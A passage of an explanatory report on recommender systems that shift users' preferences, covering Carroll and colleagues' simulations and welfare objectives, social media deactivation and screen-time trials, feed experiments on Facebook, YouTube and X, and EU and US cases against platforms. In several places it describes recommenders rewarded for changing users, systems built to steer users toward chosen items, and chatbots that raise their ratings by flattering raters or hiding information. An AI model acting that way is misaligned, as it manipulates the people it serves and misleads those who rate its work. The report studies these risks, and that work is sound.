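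All these figures come from systems trained and evaluated with the simulation's true rules of preference change. A real platform would have only the learned model, so Carroll and colleagues also trained long-horizon systems on the learned model and compared its estimates with the true values.

| Long-horizon system trained on the learned model | Sum, as the learned model estimates it | True sum |
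|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| Penalised | 15.15 | 15.52 |

Training on the learned model worked almost as well, since the penalised system's true score was close to the earlier 16.05. The learned model also ranked the two systems correctly. But it gave the unpenalised system more than twice its true score, so the more harmful system looked much safer than it was. A team could use such a model to compare systems, but a system whose estimated score passed a fixed threshold might still be harmful.

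### What the simulation takes for granted

Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that influencing users would increase engagement. Users start with tastes around 130° on the circle. The circle has two attractor points, at 80° and 270°, where users follow their preferences more consistently than people with nearby tastes do. The value of β is 1 at the first point and 4 at the second. If the feed offered every kind of item equally, the choice model would give an average engagement of 0.45 per item for a user at 80° and 0.86 for one at 270°. Under a random feed, most users drift towards 80°. A recommender trained over a long horizon moves them to 270°, where they engage more. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a penalty can counter a strong incentive, but it doesn't show how strong the incentive is on real platforms. The simulated users must also pick something from every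 slate and can never leave.

The choice model is another assumption. Carroll and colleagues tried one with the wrong values of β, and the network still estimated preferences nearly as well as a method that knew the simulation's rules. Larger errors worsened both the estimates and the predictions of users' choices. A team could detect the worse predictions in real data and use them to find a better choice model. But different preferences can lead to the same choices, so accurate predictions don't guarantee that the inferred preferences are right.

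Real people also choose with the algorithm in mind. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), an experiment with music recommendations, almost half of the participants said they deliberately shape their recommendations in everyday use. Someone might skip a song they enjoy so that the app doesn't recommend too many similar ones, and the choice model would count the skip as dislike.

The training data were also unusually convenient. In half of the logged runs, the simulated platform offered the full range of content 80% of the time, so the data already included something close to the random feed the network needed to forecast. A network trained on logs that come almost entirely from engagement ranking would have to extrapolate much further.

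### A random feed with real users

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on an Indian short-video platform with about 200 million users. The platform replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million users with randomly chosen posts, while 6 million others served as a control group. Over a month, the random feed cut time on the app by 35% and the number of posts people viewed by 14%.

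The study focused on "toxic" posts attacking India's Muslim minority. On average, people with random feeds saw 27% fewer of them. But among people who had rarely seen such posts before, the number rose from 10 a month to 13, which makes a random feed a questionable stand-in for no influence. The users most affected by the change also reported spending more time on other apps, so how people develop without one recommender depends partly on which others they use instead.

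Users' preferences barely changed. People with random feeds shared 20% fewer toxic posts. Their sharing fell less than their exposure because they became more likely to share the toxic posts they did see. A later survey found no difference in political attitudes between the groups, and was large enough to rule out differences of five percentage points or more. Using a model of users' behaviour, Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure reduces sharing by only 0.16%.

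If most tastes were this steady, natural preferences after a month would be close to initial ones. A penalty on preference shifts would then reduce engagement only slightly, because it would rarely apply. But religious hostility is probably more settled than a taste for short clips or a style of music, and a month may be too short for slow changes to show. The platform's earlier recommendations may also have helped form the attitudes that stayed the same in the survey.

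### Other evidence from real data since 2023

Milder preferences can change within minutes. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers read and rated comics from five series in a session of less than half an hour. Two groups read the same number from each series but in a different order. For one series, the groups' average enjoyment differed by 0.57 on a nine-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84). Liu and colleagues chose comics partly because most people have no strong feelings about them, and they expect smaller effects for something like music.

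Part of this difference may be boredom with repetition, which could wear off by the next day. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts whatever drives a user's choices at the moment as preferences. Boredom would therefore register as a shift in preferences, and the penalty would apply to passing boredom as well as to lasting changes in taste.

No published study appears to have tested path-specific objectives or the preference-shift penalty on a live recommender. Several later studies instead use real data to measure preference shifts or adapt to them. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) detects changes such as a reader's sudden loss of interest in children's books, so that recommendations can keep up. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) applies a measure of how hard it is for users to change their preferences to Amazon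 book ratings from 1998 to 2018. He warns that his sample may be biased and that the measure may not capture this difficulty. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) does aim to limit harm, but assumes a formula for how preferences change instead of learning one from data.

Better simulated users would make the forecasts easier to trust. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) builds them from language models, gives them a simulated daily life, and checks them against real people's ratings and online shopping sessions. The match with real behaviour improved, but according to the paper, such users may not reproduce abrupt preference shifts. A platform that relied on them to test for influence could therefore miss abrupt shifts caused by its recommender.

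Other researchers forecast preference shifts in order to cause them. *ProRL* (2026) trains a recommender to lead a user, through a series of intermediate items, towards an item that the platform has chosen and the user has never tried. The system earns reward when the user is likely to accept each item along the way, and when the series makes them more likely to accept the last one. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) says such "proactive" methods can get people out of filter bubbles and place advertisements more effectively. It adds that most earlier work doesn't make clear how the platform should choose its targets. A company that built a forecasting model to limit preference shifts would already have much of what it needs to steer its users deliberately.

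## Deciding whose judgement counts as the user's welfare

Both methods of limiting a recommender's influence use some version of the user as a reference point, such as the person they were at the start. A designer who trains for long-run welfare also has to choose a version, because a user whose tastes have changed may disagree with their earlier self about whether the change was good for them.

Much research avoids the choice by using "welfare" to mean engagement. Zhao and colleagues, for example, write of "long-term user welfare (i.e., sustained user engagement)". This would be reasonable if people always chose what was best for them. Economists use the term *revealed preference* for inferring what people want from what they choose. *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions*, an essay by economists in Tech Policy Press, argues that technology companies tacitly rely on this theory when they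 judge their products by engagement.

The theory can mislead a recommender even about people whose tastes never change. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) points out that two people who visit the same places may weigh the journey against the enjoyment differently. In an invented example, a restaurant is worth 10 to each of two people and a café near home is worth 5. The trip to the café reduces that value by 1 for both, but the trip to the restaurant reduces it by 3 for the first person and 7 for the second. The restaurant is then better for the first person (7 to 4) and the café for the second (4 to 3). A system that matches people by where they have been would send both to the restaurant. The paper proposes asking instead whether a recommendation would leave the user better off than their next-best alternative.

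Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, make a broader criticism of how researchers justify recommenders. The usual justification is that the systems estimate what users prefer and help them get it, which makes satisfied preferences the measure of a good outcome. Khosrowi and Beck call this justification "severely undertheorized and defective". They argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since contradicted. They also question whether recommenders have any genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

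The criticism applies to any system that treats minutes watched as benefit. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore behaviour altogether, since few people would swap their Netflix suggestions for random ones. But it does mean a designer can't get a definition of welfare from logs of what users do.

### Eight objectives

In their 2024 paper on users whose preferences change, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Most of them add up a user's ratings of everything the system does, and they differ mainly in which version of the user gives the ratings.

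| Objective | Version of the user it trusts | Why it appeals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards making users easier to please |
| Final reward | The user at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Approves of any influence that wins the user over |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Seems to remove any reason to change the user | Can lock the user in, or push them into a life they come to dislike |
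| Natural shifts reward | The user as they would have become without the system | Allows for ordinary change | Gives up on helping users improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, provided their preferences develop as they would have without the system | Rules out influence completely | May leave the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | The user now, for one step only | Gives the system no reason to plan a change in the user | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
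| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | Works well if the designer is right | Someone has to pick that version, and the system may still move the user away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the user could become | Leaves no version worse off than without the system | May permit only inaction |

Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning on later clicks come closest to using real-time reward, while frozen preference models come closest to using initial reward. The penalty on preference shifts combined three rewards: real-time, initial and natural shifts.

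Carroll and colleagues show that each objective fails in at least one small, invented case. These cases prove that failure is possible but don't show how common it is. Because Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows exactly how every version of the user would rate every action, more data about users would not settle which objective to choose.

### Trusting the first version or the last

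Initial reward protects Bob from a system that could turn him into a conspiracy theorist, as long as the designer records his preferences before that happens. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when his preferences are recorded, the best policy under initial reward is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he stopped believing them by chance, the system would draw him back in, even though the recovered Bob would hate it. Updating the record from time to time may not help, because Bob will go on asking for more as long as the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist.

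A system that judges outcomes by the user's initial preferences can also have an incentive to change the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, while he rates his life at −10 at every step. Using the initial preferences throughout removes the direct reward for changing them, but the change may still come with something the initial user wanted.

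Judging by the final user fails sooner than real-time reward, because converting Bob becomes worthwhile after only one step instead of at least three. If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories just once, the converted Bob rates the experience at 100, whereas the original Bob would have rated being left alone at 10. Final reward leaves out the original Bob's objection, so any influence counts as good if it makes the user approve of it. Carroll and colleagues see a similar problem in chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers, since a chatbot can raise its ratings by flattering the rater or hiding information.

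### A test that every version must accept

Carroll and colleagues propose a way to allow some influence without deciding which version of the user is right. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

Here θ is any version of the user that the system could bring about, including the present one, and EU_θ(π) is the total that this version would expect to give the policy. Every version must consider the policy at least as good as having no system. ParetoUD then picks a policy that passes this test and for which no other passing policy is better for one version without being worse for another.

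In Bob's case, over ten steps, the totals are:

| Policy | Rated by the original Bob | Rated by the converted Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 100 | −1,000 |
| Show conspiracy theories once, then stop | −10 | −800 |
| Always show them | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Leaving Bob alone is the only policy that passes the test, since the original Bob considers both other policies worse. The converted Bob gives leaving him alone a score of −1,000, but this doesn't rule it out, because the test compares each policy with inaction. This seems the right result for Bob. But the numbers are the same for Diana and her AI personal trainer, so the test requires the trainer to leave her alone too.

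The test is strict because it gives a veto to every version of the user that the system could create, however foolish. A system that can change people in more ways therefore faces more vetoes. The test works better when the versions roughly agree. For instance, a music app could introduce someone to jazz if they would mildly enjoy it now and love it later, and no other version of them would mind.

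Inaction is also hard to define for a feed. It could mean a chronological list, an empty page or a world without the app, and each would let different policies pass. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that such baselines are hard to define in practice. If only inaction passes, they suggest reconsidering whether to build the system.

### What happens when people leave or cut back

Experiments can show how people feel and what they choose after time away from a platform, though they can't settle which version of a user to trust. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, a 2020 paper by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two other economists, describes an experiment in which randomly chosen Facebook users were paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations relative to that of users who stayed. Afterwards they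 used Facebook less and valued it less. The payment people demand to give up an app, which some researchers use to measure its value, therefore depends partly on whether they have just had a break from it.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, ran a much larger version before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week, so both groups were offered money to leave. At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

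On an index of the three answers, leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.041. The Instagram result missed the researchers' preregistered threshold once they adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. In one meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, the average psychological intervention improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. People who left Facebook spent most of the freed time on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it that way. The experiment therefore mainly compares each platform with other phone apps, which may well have included other recommenders.

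### How much use people would choose in advance

A user can get real value from an app and still use it more than they would like. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, estimate the size of this excess from a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. It tested two interventions:

- Some participants earned $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their daily social media use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group.
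- Some participants could set their own daily limits for each app. Nobody paid them to, but 89% did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

The lasting effect of the payments shows that use is partly habit. A recommender that looks several weeks ahead would therefore gain from building the habit. Habit alone doesn't make people worse off, but the demand for limits suggests that many people expect to use social media more than they want to. The researchers fitted an economic model to both results and estimated that self-control problems, compounded by habit, cause 31% of that use, or 48 minutes a day.

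That figure rests on the model's assumption that users are right when they plan for tomorrow and mistaken when they are holding the phone, much as Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives priority to the reflective self. Someone who trusted the user's judgement at each moment would count none of the 48 minutes as excess.

The researchers put the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so people can heavily overuse a platform and still benefit greatly on balance. The loss estimate dates from 2020, before short-video feeds became common. Participants had step-by-step help setting their limits, and the effect would probably have been smaller without it.

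The amount of use caused by self-control problems varied widely, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13%. Paying people to cut down raised overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety showed no clear change, so an index that covers only mood, like the one in the deactivation study, could have missed most of the benefit.

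### Newer trials and their disagreements

Later studies have had different results. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, a 2025 meta-analysis of randomised trials, reports the improvement its title describes and cites an earlier review in which five of seven trials found an improvement. Liu, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Happier Without You?*, describe research on social media breaks as mixed. *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep* reports a trial in which young adults who were heavy users cut back and showed no significant gain in any of these outcomes or in emotional well-being.

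The most recent results are also mixed. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments with more than 870 people, in which asking young adults to keep to 30 or 60 minutes a day did not improve their mental health. Most of them went over the limit, so the experiments are better evidence about the effect of setting a limit than about the effect of keeping to it. According to *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (Psychiatric News, 2026), young adults who use social media often and already have symptoms of depression or anxiety may benefit from using it less. An average effect close to zero could be consistent with a real benefit for this group.

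The psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* that time on social media predicts almost nothing about young people's mental health once researchers account for personality, family and school. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, takes no position on whether the measured effects are small, but argues that the trials test something narrower than what the public is debating. In a typical trial, each participant quits for a few weeks, after years of use, while their friends carry on. Critics of social media are mostly concerned with what happened when nearly all teenagers joined and stayed for years. Someone who quits alone may still be left out of plans made online, and their friends' moods and habits still affect them.

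This matters for welfare measures as well as for trials. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song cite work by Bursztyn and colleagues in which users reported a benefit from social media when they considered it in isolation, but the estimated welfare effect became negative once the costs to non-users were included. Some people stay on a platform only because everyone else is there, so a survey that asks each user whether they would rather keep their account would record a benefit even if they would all be better off without the platform.

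None of these trials isolates the recommender's effect. They remove or limit a whole app, including friends' posts, so a designer can't tell from them whether a longer horizon would have left the same users better or worse off.

### Stand-ins for a considered judgement

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, recommends aiming for users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". A platform also needs something it can measure every day, and the institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) ranks the available evidence. Settings and controls that users choose come first. Without them, a platform can use the accounts people follow or their survey answers, then predictions of how everyone else would have answered. It can also convene small groups of users to deliberate at length about what the recommender should aim for, and apply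 their conclusions to everyone.

Each of these has a weakness. Only a fraction of users touch the controls, partly because of how platforms present them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song attribute the low use of existing time limits partly to their position deep in settings menus, noting that 89% of participants set limits when the experiment walked them through it. Giving people a choice of algorithm may not be enough either. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) concludes from an experiment that relying on such choices to prevent abuse "is not straightforward". Lists of followed accounts partly reflect what the ranking has already promoted. Surveys suffer from the non-response described earlier. A deliberating panel may be thoughtful, but after several days of discussion its members may no longer want what ordinary users want, and they could easily vote down silly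 videos that other people enjoy.

The institute also proposes an external check, which is to ask users in surveys whether they regret their time on the platform or feel they have lost control of it. These surveys would reveal a feed that keeps people up too late, but would miss influence that people come to approve of, as Alice did with her diet.

Retrospective endorsement builds a similar question into the training target. Griffith's *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations* describes a proposal by the research organisation Forethought for feeds that aim to show what users would endorse having seen, days or weeks later. Designers would learn this from later ratings and interviews. The delay lets impulses pass, but it also gives the feed time to change the user who does the rating, which is the flaw in final reward. A few days is probably a sensible compromise for most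 content, since impulses fade faster than tastes change. A designer could also credit an item only if the user asked for that kind of thing beforehand and endorsed it afterwards. This would be a rough version of unambiguous desirability, using two versions of the user instead of all of them, and it would also give no credit for welcome surprises.

Griffith thinks the main obstacle is money. He once built a recommender for a job site, where the ideal result is that the user finds work and doesn't come back. Training such a system on retention would reward it when users failed to find work. He argues that his simple algorithm worked well because the employers who paid for the site also wanted good matches. Even so, the recommendation page drew visitors away from the site's paid search results and cost the company thousands of dollars a day. Dating apps are in a worse position, since a subscriber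 who finds a partner stops paying. This is one engineer's account, but the job site is a clear case where return visits are a sign that the user hasn't been helped, and lengthening the horizon would only make the system better at bringing users back.

### The charge of paternalism

One objection to measuring welfare separately from what people choose is that it gives a company a reason to overrule their choices for their own good. The screen-time study gives this objection some weight, because about 42% of its participants had no wish to change how long they spent on their phones. A feed designed around people who lose two hours a day would take something from those participants. The company's idea of time well spent might also just reflect the tastes of its staff.

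One reply to the claim that only welfare measures are paternalistic is that ranking by engagement also involves a judgement about what is good for users. Stray and colleagues argue that no method of combining people's values is neutral. Even if a platform let users vote on its objective, someone would have to decide what to put to the vote, and users might misstate their preferences to get better recommendations. A feed has to rank items somehow, and a company that ranks them by watch time has chosen to favour what users want in the moment. This reply doesn't justify any particular welfare measure.

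Where possible, it is better to let users restrict their own later choices. In the screen-time experiment, participants who reached a limit they had set faced randomly assigned rules. Some could extend the limit at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song favour a delay because it leaves people free to change their minds but makes them decide when the temptation has eased. They apply the same idea to design features, calling a feature addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it but use it when it is there, and merely engaging if they would choose in advance to have it. Autoplay could be addictive for one person and engaging for another, so a setting that lets each user turn it off suits the problem better than a ban.

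Self-imposed limits help only people who know they need them. Participants consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones, and teenagers may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them. Someone else has to choose at least the default for these users, and the objection still partly applies.

Khosrowi and Beck's doubts would remain even if every user set every control, because people's considered wishes may still differ from what is good for them. Carroll and colleagues accept that there may be no single correct objective for someone whose preferences change. They point out that people still help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count, and suggest that designers likewise aim for acceptable trade-offs. This is harder for a platform than for a friend because, as they note, a platform's economic incentives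 often conflict with its users' well-being.

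## Examining deployed platforms from outside

People outside a company usually can't see what its recommender trains on, but they can study the feed. Researchers can record what the feed shows to test accounts. They can also ask volunteers to install a browser extension that saves or rearranges their feed, or pay them to switch to a different feed setting. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user, which gives researchers a feed to compare with the usual one. But outsiders can't retrain the system with a different reward, so they can't easily show why it behaves as it does.

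### Three claims about a feed

Someone who says that a feed makes people angry for profit is making three claims at once:

- the feed changes its users;
- the change makes them engage more;
- the change happens because training rewarded it.

Experimenters can test whether a feed changes its users by randomly assigning people to different feeds and later comparing their tastes or opinions. To learn whether that change raises engagement, they then need a post-period in which both groups use the same feed. In a hypothetical example, people who have spent three months on a personalised feed then watch a shared, non-personalised feed for 33 minutes a day, while a control group watches it for 30. This would mean that the personalised feed had made people easier to keep watching.

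The recommender might still have caused those 3 minutes by accident, as the myopic system did in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. To test whether training was responsible, experimenters would need two recommenders that differ only in whether training gives credit for engagement gained by changing users. If the 3 minutes disappear without that credit, the training reward caused them. If they remain, changing the horizon or the reward may not help, and the company would have to restrict what the feed can show.

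### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta and academics jointly ran some of the largest feed experiments, with consenting users, around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group to a chronological feed for three months. The study had 23,391 participants on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram.

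People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But the researchers detected no change in participants' political knowledge, views on issues or feelings about the opposing party.

Two companion experiments on Facebook, each with about 23,000 users, had similar results. In one, removing reshared posts reduced the political news people saw and left them knowing less about the news, but had no detectable effect on polarisation. In the other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes they had chosen in advance.

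The dispute is about what the chronological feed was compared with. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking after the election to slow false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds. Readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does. The objection matters less for the results on attitudes, but it means the experiment tested removing an algorithm that was limiting misinformation more than usual.

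Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research sound but described its independence as "by permission", because Meta's staff knew what data existed and the academics had to rely on them.

These experiments found no sign that a feed changes its users' political attitudes within three months. They did not test whether years of ranked feeds had already changed people, or whether tastes in content shift more easily than political attitudes. The drop in time spent shows that ranking holds attention, but not that it changes users in ways that make their attention easier to hold.

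### Altered recommendations on YouTube

Naijia Liu and colleagues built a site resembling YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), they describe four experiments in which they showed nearly 9,000 people either politically balanced or slanted recommendations. Even heavy slanting had limited effects on participants' policy views. But the exposure was brief, and the researchers acknowledge that academic experiments can't reliably detect very small effects.

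Yu, Haroon and colleagues ran another experiment on YouTube itself, following 2,142 frequent users for a month (*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, 2024). For some users, software played news videos in the background so that YouTube's recommender would respond as if they watched more news. The recommender then suggested more news, and these users watched more of it. Encouraging people directly to watch news had no observable effect. The additional news didn't measurably change participants' beliefs, political participation or feelings about the other party.

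Both experiments test whether recommendations change users, and both suggest that a month or less of different recommendations does little to political attitudes. The second also shows that people's viewing readily changes with their recommendations, but they may have been choosing from what YouTube offered without any change in taste. It is also unclear whether the sleep-reminder campaign on the Chinese video platform changed users' tastes.

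### Reranking and switching the feed on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on X conducted without the platform's cooperation. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, a browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 participants. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension showed people either more or fewer of them. Participants who saw fewer such posts felt warmer toward the other party and those who saw more felt colder, in both cases by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale.

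This is good evidence that the order of a feed can change how its users feel, at least for a while. Milli and colleagues had found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified hostility towards the side the reader opposes, so engagement ranking could plausibly cause such a change. But nobody has shown that people who feel colder towards the other party go on to use X more.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment from 2023, which randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active users in the United States to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm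 off had no comparable effect. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

The researchers found a likely reason for the difference. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who saw them began to follow conservative activists. They kept following those accounts after leaving the algorithmic feed, so the algorithm still affected what they saw in their chronological feeds.

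This may also help explain the null results from 2020. Guess and colleagues switched the algorithm off for people who had mostly used ranked feeds for years, and switching it off had no effect on X either. Researchers who want to know what an algorithm does to people should therefore study those who are new to it.

| Experiment | Participants | Length | Detected change in users |
|---|---|---|---|
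| Chronological feed, Facebook and Instagram | About 45,000 | 3 months | None in political attitudes |
| Fewer like-minded sources, Facebook | About 23,000 | 3 months | None in political attitudes |
| Slanted recommendations, YouTube-like site | Nearly 9,000 | Short sessions | Limited |
| Added news, YouTube | 2,142 | 1 month | More news viewing, same attitudes |
| More or less partisan hostility, X | 1,256 | 10 days | Over 2 points in 100 in feelings about the other party |
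| Algorithm switched on, X | Part of a sample of nearly 5,000 | 7 weeks | Some opinions and followed accounts |

The evidence therefore partly supports the claim that feeds change their users. The effects vary with the platform, the content and people's previous exposure, and most of those measured are small. Nearly all this work is about American politics, and it may be a poor guide to slower changes in taste or habit.

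### What is missing on engagement and training

The evidence that these changes raise engagement is much weaker. The X experiment found higher engagement while people were using the algorithm, but the feed they were seeing at the time could explain all of the increase. Google's ads study did have a post-period, and it found the opposite effect, with people who had seen poor ads less willing to click. A system can therefore change its users in a way that reduces engagement, so auditors shouldn't assume that any change they find benefits the platform.

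No published experiment appears to have tested on a live platform whether a recommender changes users because training rewarded it for doing so. Kasirzadeh and Evans have shown only that this can happen in a simulation.

Companies have come closer than outside researchers to directly testing how the horizon affects users' tastes. Such a test must vary the training objective, and YouTube's live test of SlateQ did, but the team reported engagement, not changes in tastes. If YouTube had then shown both groups the same non-personalised page for a few weeks, the test could have revealed whether the longer horizon had changed their tastes differently from the shorter one.

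Even that would leave some doubt, because a longer horizon also changes what people see for harmless reasons, such as avoiding clickbait. A better test would add a third group whose recommender is trained over the same long horizon, but on clicks predicted by a frozen model of each user's original preferences. If the frozen model were accurate and only the ordinary long-horizon system shifted people towards tastes that bring more engagement, the shift probably happened because its training rewarded changing users' tastes.

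Internal documents can't replace such a test. They may show that staff wanted people to spend more time in an app, and even that the reward counted that time, but they can't show which of the many possible ways to increase time in the app the model learned.

### The European Commission's cases

The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these duties. The Commission does not have to prove what a recommender learned in training to show that the company failed to examine it properly. All three cases below are at a preliminary stage, where the Commission has set out its objections and the company can still reply.

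In preliminary findings from February 2026, the European Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender as addictive features of TikTok, and said the company had not adequately assessed how they could harm users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

The European Commission made a similar case against Meta on 10 July. According to *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), constantly showing new content puts people into "autopilot mode" and contributes to compulsive use. The Commission says Meta disregarded information about how long minors spend on its apps at night, and that users can easily dismiss the apps' time-management tools. It drew on Meta's risk reports and internal data, scientific research and interviews with experts, including specialists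 in behavioural addiction.

The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender less engagement-oriented. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, calls the legal basis contestable.

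The press release gives no effect sizes and doesn't separate the recommender's contribution from that of scrolling or autoplay. "Less engagement-oriented" also doesn't specify an objective for the recommender. Meta might replace predicted clicks with return visits over 60 days and argue that it had complied, although return visits are also engagement.

The case announced on 6 November is more directly about recommendations. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called the case the EU's first direct challenge to the engagement-based recommender of a major social media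 platform.

A feed can show people one sad video after another without changing their preferences. If someone who is already unhappy watches sad videos, the recommender responds with more. The alleged harm comes from the repetition, and it could occur even if the recommender ignored future rewards (γ = 0). Showing that TikTok's feed creates such sequences would therefore not show that the feed makes people want them, or that training rewarded it for making people unhappy.

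TikTok tries to break up these sequences. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined the company's 2025 risk report, which describes models that avoid recommending a run of similar videos on themes that may become harmful through repetition. The report doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok allows. As evidence that the remaining risk is "medium", it cites removals of videos that break the rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the models act on videos that TikTok permits, so, as Isola points out, removals can't show whether someone still gets a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

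### Evidence on design features

The EU's research service, the Joint Research Centre, helps gather evidence for these cases through its centre for studying algorithms. The Joint Research Centre's *Addictive online design* (2026) reviews common addictive features, the psychological mechanisms behind them, their risks to well-being, and the evidence on how well policies work, including gaps and disagreements. Such a review is a sensible starting point for deciding which features to examine, but a regulator still has to show what they do on the platform in question. Evidence about autoplay or scrolling also concerns how an app presents items, so it would apply even if the recommender chose them at random.

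Two new EU proposals, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, would regulate such features directly. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Isola expected the Digital Fairness Act to require effective controls for turning off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

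The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. It adds that a definition based on "excessive" use could cover books and television. This is a fair objection to the word "addictive", and high engagement alone doesn't prove addiction. But the objection has less force against the practical case for controls. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment, most people who were offered a way to limit their own use took it, and that result doesn't depend on diagnosing anyone with addiction.

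### The American trials

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. TikTok had settled before the trial. The Members' Research Service (2026), which works for the European Parliament, calls the $6 million in damages insignificant for companies of this size but thinks the precedent could influence how they design their platforms.

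A judge refused to overturn a $6 million jury verdict against Meta and YouTube over social media addiction (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta then appealed, and it disputes the jury's conclusion that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). YouTube has also appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

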